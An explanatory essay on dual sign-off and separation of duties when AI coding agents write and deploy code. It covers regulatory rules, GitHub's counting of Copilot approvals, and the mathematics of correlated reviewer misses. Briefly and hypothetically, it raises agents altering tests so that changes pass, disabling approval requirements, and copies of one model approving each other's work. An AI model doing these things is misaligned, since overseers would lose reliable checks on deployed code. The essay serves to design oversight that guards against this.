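# Dual sign-off and separation of duties for AI systems that deploy code

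## What two approvals before deployment mean

Dual sign-off is a rule that a software change goes ahead only if two approvers, neither of them its author, accept it. It is one form of separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive task so that no single party can propose, approve and carry it out. Banks and accounting departments relied on such controls before they had computers. Software teams have their own version in code review, where a colleague reads a change before it enters the shared code.

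The author of the change is increasingly a coding agent, an AI system that uses tools to write, test, merge or deploy software with little step-by-step direction. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. The same paper points out that review developed around an author who stayed with the change, a colleague whom others could later ask about its purpose. Once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask, and the approver has the text of the change, the documents that came with it, and whatever they happen to know about what the business wanted.

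### The path of a change

Suppose an online retailer wants its support system to pay small refunds without a clerk. The finance department allows up to 500 dollars per customer per day. An agent writes the specification, which states what the software must do, but changes the limit to 500 dollars per request. Nothing in the specification looks odd, but a customer who files ten requests in an afternoon can now collect 5,000 dollars.

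Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with the company's coding agent, describes a path that such a change could take. Each stage ends with a file that the next stage starts from. The person with the idea discusses it with the agent, which records it in an intent file. The agent expands the intent into a specification, agrees on an implementation plan with an engineer, and writes code and tests. It then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it joins the shared code. Automated tests run, and after approval the change goes to production, the live system that customers use. Approvals can happen at five points along this path.

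| What the approver accepts | Approver in Anthropic's playbook | What an approval there can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Product owner | An idea not worth building, a missing constraint |
| Specification | Product owner, who consults a technical lead on riskier work | A requirement that departs from the intention, a clash between policies |
| Plan | Engineer, or a technical lead or architect for riskier work | A dangerous order of work, missing tests |
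| Pull request | Code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code | Bugs, security holes, departures from the specification or plan |
| Release | Release manager | Bad timing, missing tests or approvals, no way back |

The specification is the natural place to stop the refund error, because no code exists yet. At Anthropic, the product owner, who did not write the specification, compares it with the original idea, and a person always decides whether to proceed. If the intent file contains the words "per customer per day", a person or a machine can find the mismatch by comparing the two files. But if the originator wrote only "up to 500 dollars" and left the agent to fill in the rest, the files match, and only an approver who knows what finance meant can catch the error.

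Anthropic also instructs the agent to flag areas of concern and the product owner to work through those first. In the company's sample specification, for an insurer's customer portal, the agent flags a conflict between a policy that requires a date beside every claim status and one that forbids stating a payment date as a commitment. The agent could read both policies. In the refund specification, "per request" doesn't conflict with any text, so the agent probably wouldn't flag that line, even though it is the one that matters.

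The agent then writes the code and tests. One test checks that the system pays a 500-dollar request and refuses one for 501 dollars, and perhaps another checks that it pays two 400-dollar requests from the same customer on the same day. Every test passes. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns that a passing change is not necessarily acceptable, because the agent may have changed the tests, and Anthropic recommends automatically blocking edits to test files while an agent fixes a bug. In the refund case, nobody tampers with the tests. They pass because the agent derived them from the sentence that contains the mistake.

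Review of the pull request can fail in the same way. Anthropic describes an AI reviewer that compares each change with the specification and the plan. In its example, the reviewer catches a web panel that fetches data every time it redraws, though the plan requires it to store the answer because the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who saw only the changed lines would have had no reason to object. But the same comparison would approve the refund code, which does exactly what its specification requires. An approver's evidence source is whatever the approver consults to judge a change, whether data, a test or a document, and here the evidence source is wrong. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) surveyed two engineers at a fintech startup about their own reviewing. Both reported that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the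 changed lines. The sample is very small and the engineers were answering their own manager, but the refund case shows why their answer is plausible.

The last stage is the production gate, which blocks a change until the required approvals and tests are present. The playbook's sample gate is a short script that stops a production deployment if no release authorization exists, but it does not examine the change. A release manager who sees passing tests and a finished review sees a complete file. The manager will catch the refund error only if somebody has stated the limit plainly in the release notes and the manager, or a colleague in finance, reads them knowing the intended limit.

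It is hard to say how often agents produce this sort of error. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One, a software architect, said that the quality of a specification now directly affects the quality of the code, because language models generate code from weak input that an experienced engineer would challenge. The architect spent two thirds of their working time refining specifications. Three others described code that looked right but was hard to validate in context, which Stolze and Strässle call false correctness. One of the three described it as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Five interviews cannot yield a rate, and the cases mostly concern architecture and maintenance rather than a business rule with the wrong meaning, but they make the mechanism credible.

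Approving a change also differs from answering the permission prompts that many agents show while they work, which ask a developer to allow a single command or file edit. A developer could allow every command in the refund task without ever seeing the limit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a direction for future studies to assess, that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, in addition to seeking permission for single actions. The agent would then at least ask a person about the limit at the right time.

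### What counts as two

People use the terms for these controls loosely, and the looseness hides a difference of one whole approver. The four-eyes rule, the form common in human organizations, requires a second person to check what the first has done. The four eyes belong to two people, and one of them is the author. So if an agent writes the refund code and an engineer accepts it, two parties have taken part but there is only one approval. Dual sign-off needs a third party. Manji's startup ran the version with one approval: a change could enter the main code only with an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test, both before the merge and both on the exact revision merged. (A revision is one exact version of a change, with an identifier to which an approval can refer.)

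Separation of duties covers more than dual sign-off because it also governs who may deploy code and who may change the approval requirement. If a team requires two approvals on every change but lets the agent turn that requirement off, it has dual sign-off in its settings but no meaningful separation of duties. A team can also separate duties with only one code approval, for example by having an agent write the code, one engineer approve it and a release manager deploy it.

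The smallest rule that deserves the name of dual sign-off can be put formally. Let *r* be a revision and *A*(*r*) the set of its authors. The gate may release *r* only if there are approvers *p* and *q* such that:

1. neither *p* nor *q* belongs to *A*(*r*);
2. *p* ≠ *q*;
3. *p* and *q* have both approved *r* itself before its release, and neither has withdrawn the approval.

The rule needs a set of authors because an agent usually works at somebody's request. An engineer who instructs the agent and then approves the result is checking work done to their own instructions. Manji notes that GitHub, where many teams keep their code, does not count the requester's approval of work by GitHub's own coding agent. The requirement that *p* and *q* differ stops one party from approving twice. The condition that both approvals apply to the same revision is easier to overlook. Suppose a finance manager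 accepts a version of the refund code with a daily limit, the agent then replaces it with a version that has a limit per request, and an engineer accepts the replacement. The record contains two approvals, but they are for different versions.

The rule does not require *p* and *q* to be people. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an administrator can let an approval from the company's AI reviewer count toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval just as they would a human reviewer's. Anthropic maintains in its playbook that its process preserves separation of duties because the agent that wrote the code cannot approve it, although the process also assumes a human approval at the gate. In its course on the same process, Anthropic explains that the separation holds only if the gate requires a person's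 approval, because a plain count of approvals may include a bot's. The course's version is more exact, since an agent that cannot approve its own work may still get an approval from another agent, and the two may be copies of one model under different names.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), which specifies a store of documents for AI agents to consult, formalizes the rule that authors cannot approve their own work. Under its Authorial Separation condition, whoever moves a version of a document from draft to published must not be the author of that version, even if they have full reviewing rights. The system enforces this in the programming interface that changes a document's status, not in the user interface, so a faulty or altered client program cannot skip it. The condition is easy enough to apply to code, but it requires one approval by a non-author rather than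 two, and it applies only in what the paper calls governed mode. By default, the system approves new documents automatically.

The condition is a requirement on the system, not a claim to be proved, although the paper labels it a proposition. The inequality compares identifiers, typically email addresses, so it cannot establish that they belong to two different people or that either person has understood the document. Sulpovar and colleagues also exclude from their threat model a reviewer who approves misinformation and an intruder who impersonates an authorized user.

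### Where the idea comes from

The classic statement of this idea in computer security is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles is separation of privilege: where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. They credit the observation to Roger Needham in 1973. The mechanism's owner can keep the keys apart and make different programs, organizations or individuals responsible for them, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. They also mention a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is very close to dual sign-off for code.

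Saltzer and Schroeder's list of possible key-holders includes programs. Another of their eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on, because each shared part is a possible path between them and a mistake in it can harm them all. They had the users of a time-sharing computer in mind, but the concern extends naturally to two approvers that run on one model. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely but is not enough on its own to reject it.

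David Clark and David Wilson drew on accounting in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care less about secrecy than about integrity, the prevention of fraud and error in their records. They described two ways to protect integrity. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change data only through fixed procedures that keep the records consistent with each other, as double-entry bookkeeping does. The second is separation of duty. In a purchase, for example, different people authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorize the payment. Clark and Wilson recommended this because a computer cannot directly check its records against the outside world. If different people handle the parts of an operation and don't conspire, the records will probably match what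 happened.

The refund specification fails on this point. The specification, code and tests are consistent with each other, but none of them matches what the business wants. Checking them against each other will not reveal the problem, so someone has to bring in outside knowledge. Clark and Wilson also held that a person who may create or certify a procedure should not be able to execute it. Under that rule, the agent that wrote the refund code could not run it on live payments.

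Clark and Wilson's rules did not settle how to build a separation-of-duty control. In a reply, Nash and Poland described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions under a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but did not satisfy those rules. They also drew attention to dynamic separation of duty, in which the restriction applies to the item being handled rather than to a person's permanent role. Code review normally works this way. An engineer may write one change and approve the next, as long as nobody does both for the same change.

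### Error and misuse

The words "per request" could enter the specification because the agent misread the request, or because a dishonest support clerk with friends among the customers put them there. Two approvals are supposed to help in both cases, but for different reasons. Each case requires a different kind of independence between the approvers, and they may have one kind without the other.

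A second approver helps catch errors only by noticing what the first one missed. If the specification for refund code gives the wrong limit, two engineers who both check the code against it will each make a false approval, meaning they accept a change that should not go through. A third engineer doing the same check would too. Approvers are independent when a miss by the first does not make a miss by the second more likely. Anything that makes both err together is a shared cause, such as a common model, data set, screen or account, or in this case the specification. An engineer and someone from finance would do far better, even if neither is especially careful, because the finance person knows the intended limit. Each added approver can also make a false rejection, which stops a sound change. *(No) Separation of Concerns* suggests a second reviewer only for changes that involve certain kinds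 of choice, but nobody has yet tested this recommendation with software teams.

The second approval is meant to prevent misuse by forcing a wrongdoer to win over or compromise two parties instead of one. For this purpose, approvals are independent if no single bribe, order, stolen password or trick is enough to get both. The two engineers who share a blind spot may be fairly independent in this sense if they have their own credentials and neither reports to the other. The engineer and the finance manager, who are useful against error, offer little protection against misuse if one administrator can log in as both of them.

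The two aims overlap when the wrongdoer relies on deception. The dishonest clerk does not need to bribe anyone if both approvers will overlook the words "per request", and two honest approvers can miss a planted flaw that looks like ordinary wording just as they can miss a mistake. Separate credentials and loyalties protect against theft and collusion, but protecting against deception also requires approvers who notice different things. Two copies of one model can easily have separate credentials, so that a thief would have to steal both, but the second copy may still miss a flaw the first missed or be misled by the same text.

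## What finance and software rules require of a second approver

Banks usually control outgoing payments with maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters the payment. Another, the checker, compares it with the invoice or the customer's instruction and releases it. The payment system should prevent one login from doing both. This is a four-eyes rule, which requires one fewer approval than dual sign-off. A bank can add a third person for large sums, as Citibank did with its three-person approval.

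Controls over financial reporting divide the work more broadly. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's management to assess these controls every year. Many companies use a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. Under that framework, management should give incompatible duties to different people. For example, someone who can add a supplier to the books shouldn't also be able to pay that supplier. If an office is too small to split the duties, management can substitute another control, such as a later check of every payment.

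Germany's banking supervisor, BaFin, has a more specific rule for loans. Its 2023 circular on risk management generally requires two approving votes, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from a back office that does not. The two offices stay separate up to the level of the management board. A bank may accept a single vote for loans whose risk it considers immaterial. When two votes are required, the second has to come from someone with less to gain from approving the loan. Applied to the refund limit, the rule would require one vote from engineering and one from finance.

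### Whether the author can be one of the two

Software rules differ on how many people must agree and on whether the author may be one of them. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to organizations that handle card data, requires a review of custom software before release. If people do the review, the reviewer must not be the code's author and must know both code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change. The council accepts as management a person who is formally accountable for releases and is neither the author nor the reviewer. On that reading, the author, reviewer and approver must be three different people, so the rule amounts to dual sign-off.

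The manager's approval serves a different purpose from the reviewer's. The council explains that management approval "that the code was reviewed" makes the process harder to bypass. A manager could serve that purpose by confirming that a review took place, without reading the code. This helps prevent an engineer from skipping review, but it does little to catch a mistake that the reviewer missed.

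US federal agencies choose their security controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under AC-5, the control on separation of duties, each organization decides and documents which duties to separate, then sets access rights to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. A coding agent that could both lower the number of required approvals and edit the approval log would break that rule, even if it never approved a change.

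Another entry, AC-3(2), covers dual authorization, also called two-person control. The organization chooses which privileged commands need approval from two authorized individuals before they can run. CM-5(4) applies the same idea to changes in selected parts of a system. Under the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, two qualified individuals approve and implement the change, and both are accountable for it.

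Neither entry bars the author of a change from being one of its two approvers. An engineer who writes a change and a colleague who agrees with it count as two authorized individuals, so an organization that wants two approvals from people other than the author has to add that condition itself, most naturally under AC-5. CM-5(4) also describes a narrow review, in which the two people need the skill to determine whether a proposed change correctly implements an approved one. In the refund case, the approved specification already contains the error, so a change that implements it correctly would pass.

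SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, is the closest fit for a team with coding agents. It grades how well an organization controls its source code, and its fourth and highest level requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch, the line of code from which releases come. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, as in an ordinary four-eyes rule, or two different reviewers. The second option is for changes whose uploader the organization does not trust to approve anything. Approvals must cover the final revision and apply only to one context, such as a particular branch, so moving approved code elsewhere generally requires a new review.

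SOC 2, the audit report that many software companies show to customers, is looser. Its criterion for changes, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorize, test, approve and document them, but does not require two people to review them. The company designs its own controls, and the auditor tests those. A business like Manji's fintech startup, which was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, therefore has to decide how many approvals to require.

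### Whether an approver must be a person

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one. If an agent uploads the refund code through its own account, two different people have to review it, which is dual sign-off with human approvers. But if an engineer asks the agent for the code and uploads it under their own name, the engineer counts as one trusted person, and only one colleague has to review it. This holds even if the code is identical and the engineer hasn't read it.

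SLSA has a separate category, the trusted robot, for automation that an organization authorizes to act in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase no one party can influence alone. An organization may give such a robot a permanent exception, for example to merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories. The exception covers only the robot's own changes, so it does not let the robot act as one of the two reviewers of someone else's change.

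A general coding agent probably does not fit this category. Dependabot does one narrow job, whereas an engineer can direct a coding agent to write almost anything, and text the agent reads while working can redirect it too. The definition refers only to the robot's identity and codebase, so an organization could argue that its agent qualifies because no single engineer can alter the model or the program around it. That reading would fit the wording but defeat much of the purpose, because one person's instructions could still determine what enters the code unreviewed.

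NIST's control catalog uses the word "individuals" when it describes dual authorization. Elsewhere it distinguishes users from processes that act on their behalf, and an agent logged in as an engineer appears to be such a process. On that reading, the engineer and the agent together count as one individual. NIST may issue more specific guidance, since it has proposed overlays (adapted sets of controls) for single agents and for multi-agent systems.

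The payment card standard is more permissive. The PCI Security Standards Council allows code review to be manual, automated or both, and only manual review requires management approval and a reviewer other than the author. Read literally, the standard lets a company avoid both conditions by replacing its human reviewers with an automated one, though separate rules on change control still require documented approval by authorized parties. An AI reviewer would seem to count as automated, because the review requirement doesn't limit the term to code scanners, which search for known kinds of flaw, although the council may well have had those in mind.

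The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check an AI system's output, though for remote biometric identification rather than code deployment. In this kind of identification, a system names a person from, for example, a camera image. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's provision on human oversight as of July 2026. Under paragraph 5, the organization using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The oversight measures that the provider builds in or specifies must ensure this.

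This structure is very close to dual sign-off for an agent's work, with an AI system that proposes and two people who accept. The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not merely endorse the first person's answer. It does not clearly require different evidence, and two people who study the same blurred image may make the same mistake. The paragraph does not apply to ordinary software deployment.

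### How GitHub counts an AI's approval

Since 1 September 2026, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, has been able to give one of a pull request's required approvals if an administrator allows it. GitHub calls this feature a public preview. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment does not affect the number of approvals.

Administrators can limit where Copilot may approve changes. An enterprise can keep the permission off everywhere or leave the choice to its organizations, and an organization can pass the choice to individual code repositories. Within a repository, the administrator can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The online retailer could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but require a person to approve changes to the folder that contains the refund rules. This is a sensible way to limit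 the damage, provided that the rules really are in that folder and nobody can move them without human approval.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* confirms the rule that Manji noted. When Copilot wrote the changes, the requester's approval does not count, and another reviewer must approve them before the merge. In an earlier wording, from May 2026, GitHub explained that the requester can still click to approve, but that this approval is not counted toward the total.

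But the documentation does not specify that the other reviewer must be a person. GitHub has also extended Copilot's full code review to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent, which used to receive a more limited review when the request was automatic. The announcement does not state whether an approval from that review can count toward the required number. If it can, Copilot could both write a change and give the only required approval in a repository that requires one approval and has Copilot approvals turned on. A team can prevent this by leaving Copilot approvals off for the paths that matter.

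When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub also requires a person to approve the repository's automated workflows, including tests, before they run, because they can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub advises particular care with changes to the workflow files themselves. Administrators can remove this requirement too, in which case the workflows run the agent's code before anyone has looked at it.

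### Optional controls and exceptions

A control in NIST's catalog applies to an organization only once the organization adopts it. Agencies normally start with a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and adapt it. None of the three baselines includes dual authorization for privileged commands, according to the listing in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, so an agency could start from the high-impact baseline and never require a second person to approve those commands. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* acknowledges that the baselines do not address insider threats and that an organization facing them will probably need further controls. Dual authorization is among the obvious candidates, since NIST describes it as a defense against insiders. The wording of the controls discussed here comes from release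 5.1 of the catalog, while FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, uses release 5.2.0.

Exceptions to dual sign-off are usually for emergencies. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, and a separate entry allows an override that leaves an audit record. If the refund code starts paying out thousands of dollars a minute, the retailer will want one person to be able to switch it off. The case for letting one person release new code is much weaker, so a careful rule would separate the two permissions.

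*AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets graduated approval requirements for changes to AI agents, such as new tools or instructions. It doesn't cover the code that agents write, but its method would transfer easily. Minor edits need only automated checks, while new tool integrations also need a colleague's review. Giving an agent more autonomy, switching its model or changing its guardrails requires several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner. AWS warns that requiring human sign-off on every change creates bottlenecks and gives people a reason to bypass the process.

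Pairing a technical lead with a business owner resembles BaFin's two votes, and it would suit the refund case well if the change ever reached that tier. It might not, because "per customer per day" and "per request" differ by only a few words, and a hurried engineer could class the change as a wording edit. That would be wrong under AWS's definition, which reserves the lowest tier for edits that cannot materially alter behavior, but no approver would be involved until somebody noticed the error. AWS also suggests that when an approver doesn't respond in time, the system should send riskier changes to a backup and may approve low-risk ones automatically, which leaves an approval on file that no approver gave.

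The European rule has exceptions and has not yet begun to apply. The requirement for two people does not cover systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Remote identification is especially consequential in those fields, so much of the protection depends on what legislators decide. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometric systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must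 comply by 2 August 2030.

### What an assessor can verify

These texts are good evidence of what organizations must do and record, but they contain no measurements of how many faulty or malicious changes a second approver stops. The payment card standard is the clearest example. One of its stated objectives is that manual code review should be effective at discovering security vulnerabilities. To test this, the PCI Security Standards Council has assessors examine written procedures, inspect evidence of past changes and interview staff. These steps can show that a qualified colleague reviewed each change and that a manager approved it. They do not include planting flaws and counting how many the colleague misses, which an assessor would have to do to learn whether the colleague would have found a flaw.

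SLSA has stricter requirements for records. The system that hosts the code must produce tamper-resistant evidence, at the time of each change, of who made it and which controls were in force. If a team switches a control off, its claim to continuous enforcement lapses and has to start again from a later revision. An agent that disabled the review requirement for ten minutes would therefore leave a visible break in enforcement. SLSA justifies two-party review on the grounds that it makes malicious changes harder to introduce and makes the code more likely to reflect the organization's intent. Both reasons are plausible, but the specification offers no data to support them.

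### What the rules take for granted

Most of these rules come from workplaces where every approver was a person, so they leave much unstated. SLSA calls for two different people and uses accounts to tell them apart. BaFin adds that the two should have different interests. NIST and the card council want approvers whom the organization can hold accountable. NIST recommends rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, which assumes that collusion takes time and trust to arrange. The card council observes that code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code, which assumes a reviewer who can read only so much in a day.

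The table shows how well four possible pairs of approvers meet these assumptions. The entries are judgments about how such pairs typically work, and a particular installation could do better or worse.

| Assumption | Two people | A person and an agent | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Usually holds, unless they share a login or one administrator controls both accounts | Holds if the agent has its own account and the person cannot operate it | Can hold, but one operator may control both accounts | Can hold in the access records, although one model stands behind both names |
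| Separate interests | Holds in part; they may share a manager and a deadline | Doubtful if the person writes the agent's instructions | Depends on who instructs each model and on how each was trained | Fails for any tendency that comes from training; separate instructions may help a little |
| Personal liability | Holds for both | Holds only for the person | Fails; responsibility stays with the people who deployed the models | Fails for the same reason |
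| Difficulty of collusion | Holds fairly well; a wrongdoer needs a willing partner, who may report the attempt | Weak if the person can steer the agent | A deceptive text has to mislead both models, but an operator who controls both needs no partner | Weak; a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other |
| Limited speed | Holds for both | Holds for the person, who may skim in order to keep up | Largely fails | Largely fails |

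Approval by a person and an agent can be a reasonable compromise if somebody else runs the agent. But a dishonest engineer who is the human approver and also writes the agent's instructions would not have to persuade a colleague to overlook the refund limit. It might be enough to add a sentence to those instructions, perhaps one that describes the limit per request as settled policy. GitHub does not count the requester's approval of Copilot's work. That rule covers the case where the agent is the author, but not the case where an engineer controls the agent that approves.

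Rotating approvers does not help when they are all copies of one model. Moving a clerk to another desk interrupts collusion between two people, but a new copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the last. Liability is also hard to replace. Someone who signs off on a release can lose their job over it, which presumably makes at least some people read more carefully. A model has no comparable stake, so a company that counts a model's approval still has to name a person who is accountable for the result.

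Slow human approvers delay sound changes, but they also limit how many bad ones a careless or dishonest pair can release in a day. Most of that limit disappears when one model writes the code and another approves it. GitHub has dropped Copilot's cap of 300 files or 20,000 lines per pull request. A human reviewing a pull request that large could not realistically follow the PCI Security Standards Council's advice about reviewing small amounts of code.

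NIST does define independence for machines, but in an unrelated part of its catalog, on filters that inspect data as it moves between networks with different security levels. It recommends redundant and independent filters so that no single failure defeats the check. Independent filters, by its definition, have different code bases and supporting libraries and run in separate processes. Its example is a pair of image filters that use libraries from different vendors. Two copies of one model would fail that test even if they used separate accounts. Two models from different companies would probably pass, but they may have learned from much of the same text, which comparing their code bases would not reveal.

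## How much a second approval adds when errors are shared

Suppose an approver misses 20% of defective changes. If a second approver is equally good and the two miss defects independently, only 4% of defective changes will get past both, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The case for a second approval usually rests on this multiplication, but it gives too low a figure when a miss by one approver makes a miss by the other more likely.

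### The chance that both miss

Pick a defect at random. Let *X*₁ be 1 if the first approver misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. Both approvers miss exactly when the product *X*₁*X*₂ is 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore:

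P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each approver misses 20% of defects, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. That is 4% if *ρ* is 0, 12% if it is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the second approver adds nothing. When both miss rates equal *p*, the second approver lowers the share of missed defects by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*), so *ρ* is the fraction of an independent second approver's benefit that the team loses.

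Correlated errors increase the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each approver misses few defects. Two independent approvers who each miss 2% of defects would both miss 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If their errors are correlated at *ρ* = 0.5, they both miss 1.02%, about 25 times as many.

The approvers' miss rates can keep the correlation *ρ* from reaching −1 or 1. If one approver misses 10% of defects and the other 40%, they can jointly miss at most 10%, so *ρ* can't exceed about 0.41. Two approvers who each miss 20% of defects but never the same one have a negative correlation, −0.25.

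### Why separate checkers miss the same defects

Approvers can make correlated errors without communicating. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why for a related problem at NASA. Engineers hoped to make flight-control software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee examined what happens if some inputs are harder than others for every team.

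Their argument carries over to approvers. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of possible approvers who would miss defect *x*, which measures how difficult *x* is to spot. Two approvers, picked separately and working alone, both miss *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all defects, this gives:

P(both miss) = E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*)

Here *p* is the average miss rate, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between defects. Suppose 80% of defects are easy and each approver misses them 5% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and each approver misses them 80% of the time. The average miss rate is again 20%. But two approvers both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13% of defects, more than three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation is Var(*θ*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 0.56, even though neither approver influenced the other.

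Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to make the same point. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins are independent only if the condition doesn't change the probability of tails. Similarly, two approvers' errors would be independent only if every defect were equally hard to spot, which is very unlikely in real software.

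Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy even when failures are rare. In one illustration, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, whereas independent failures would have allowed a cut of more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies and chose the distribution themselves, so these numbers show only what could happen. Knight and Leveson's experiment the following year did find strongly dependent failures in separately written programs.

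For two runs of one AI model, *θ*(*x*) is the proportion of that model's runs that miss the defect. If the model misses some defects on every run and catches all the others on every run, *θ* is always 0 or 1. Its variance is then *p*(1 − *p*), the correlation is 1, and a second run catches nothing the first missed. Randomness in the model's output brings the correlation below 1, but a second run then helps only with defects that the model catches on some runs and misses on others.

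### What a different method can add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, *θ*A and *θ*B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = *p*A*p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the defects that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then catches more defects than two independent checkers would.

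*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this to the detection of faults in a single program, which is much closer to what approvers do. Its data came from an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Among the students whose results counted, the 27 who read the code missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and the 36 who ran tests missed 48.3%.

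| Pair | Both miss, from the fault-by-fault data | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair of one tester and one reader did better than two readers, even though testers were the weaker group. The two groups tended to miss different faults: 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, and 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed. The correlation between two readers' misses is about 0.26, and for a mixed pair it is slightly negative. Littlewood and colleagues did not test actual pairs. They calculated the pair results from individual miss rates, assuming that the two people work separately. Students who know that a program contains faults may also search differently from engineers approving routine changes.

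The advantage also varied between the programs. In one, the mixed pair missed 17.9% of the faults, while independence predicts 21.7%. In the other, it missed 19.9%, slightly more than the predicted 19.4% but still fewer than two people using the same method missed. So a different method can be worth having even if its misses overlap somewhat with those of the first.

For AI approvers, changing the review method or the source of evidence is therefore more promising than running the same review again. Using a different model may also help, but only to the extent that it misses different errors, which experimenters can measure. Training can also reduce that difference. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A team that tunes both of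 its AI reviewers on the same list of past incidents could expect each reviewer to miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining misses to be common to both.

### A scale for dependence

A team without measurements can use a scale from nuclear power, where analysts have long had to estimate how often a checker will miss an operator's mistake. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out five levels of dependence between two tasks, as part of a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The final edition, from 1983, gives a formula for each level, where *N* is the chance that the second person would fail if the first had no influence.

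| Level | Chance the second fails after the first fails | With *N* = 20% | Both fail | Equivalent *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 20% | 4% | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 24% | 4.8% | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 31% | 6.3% | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 60% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 1 |

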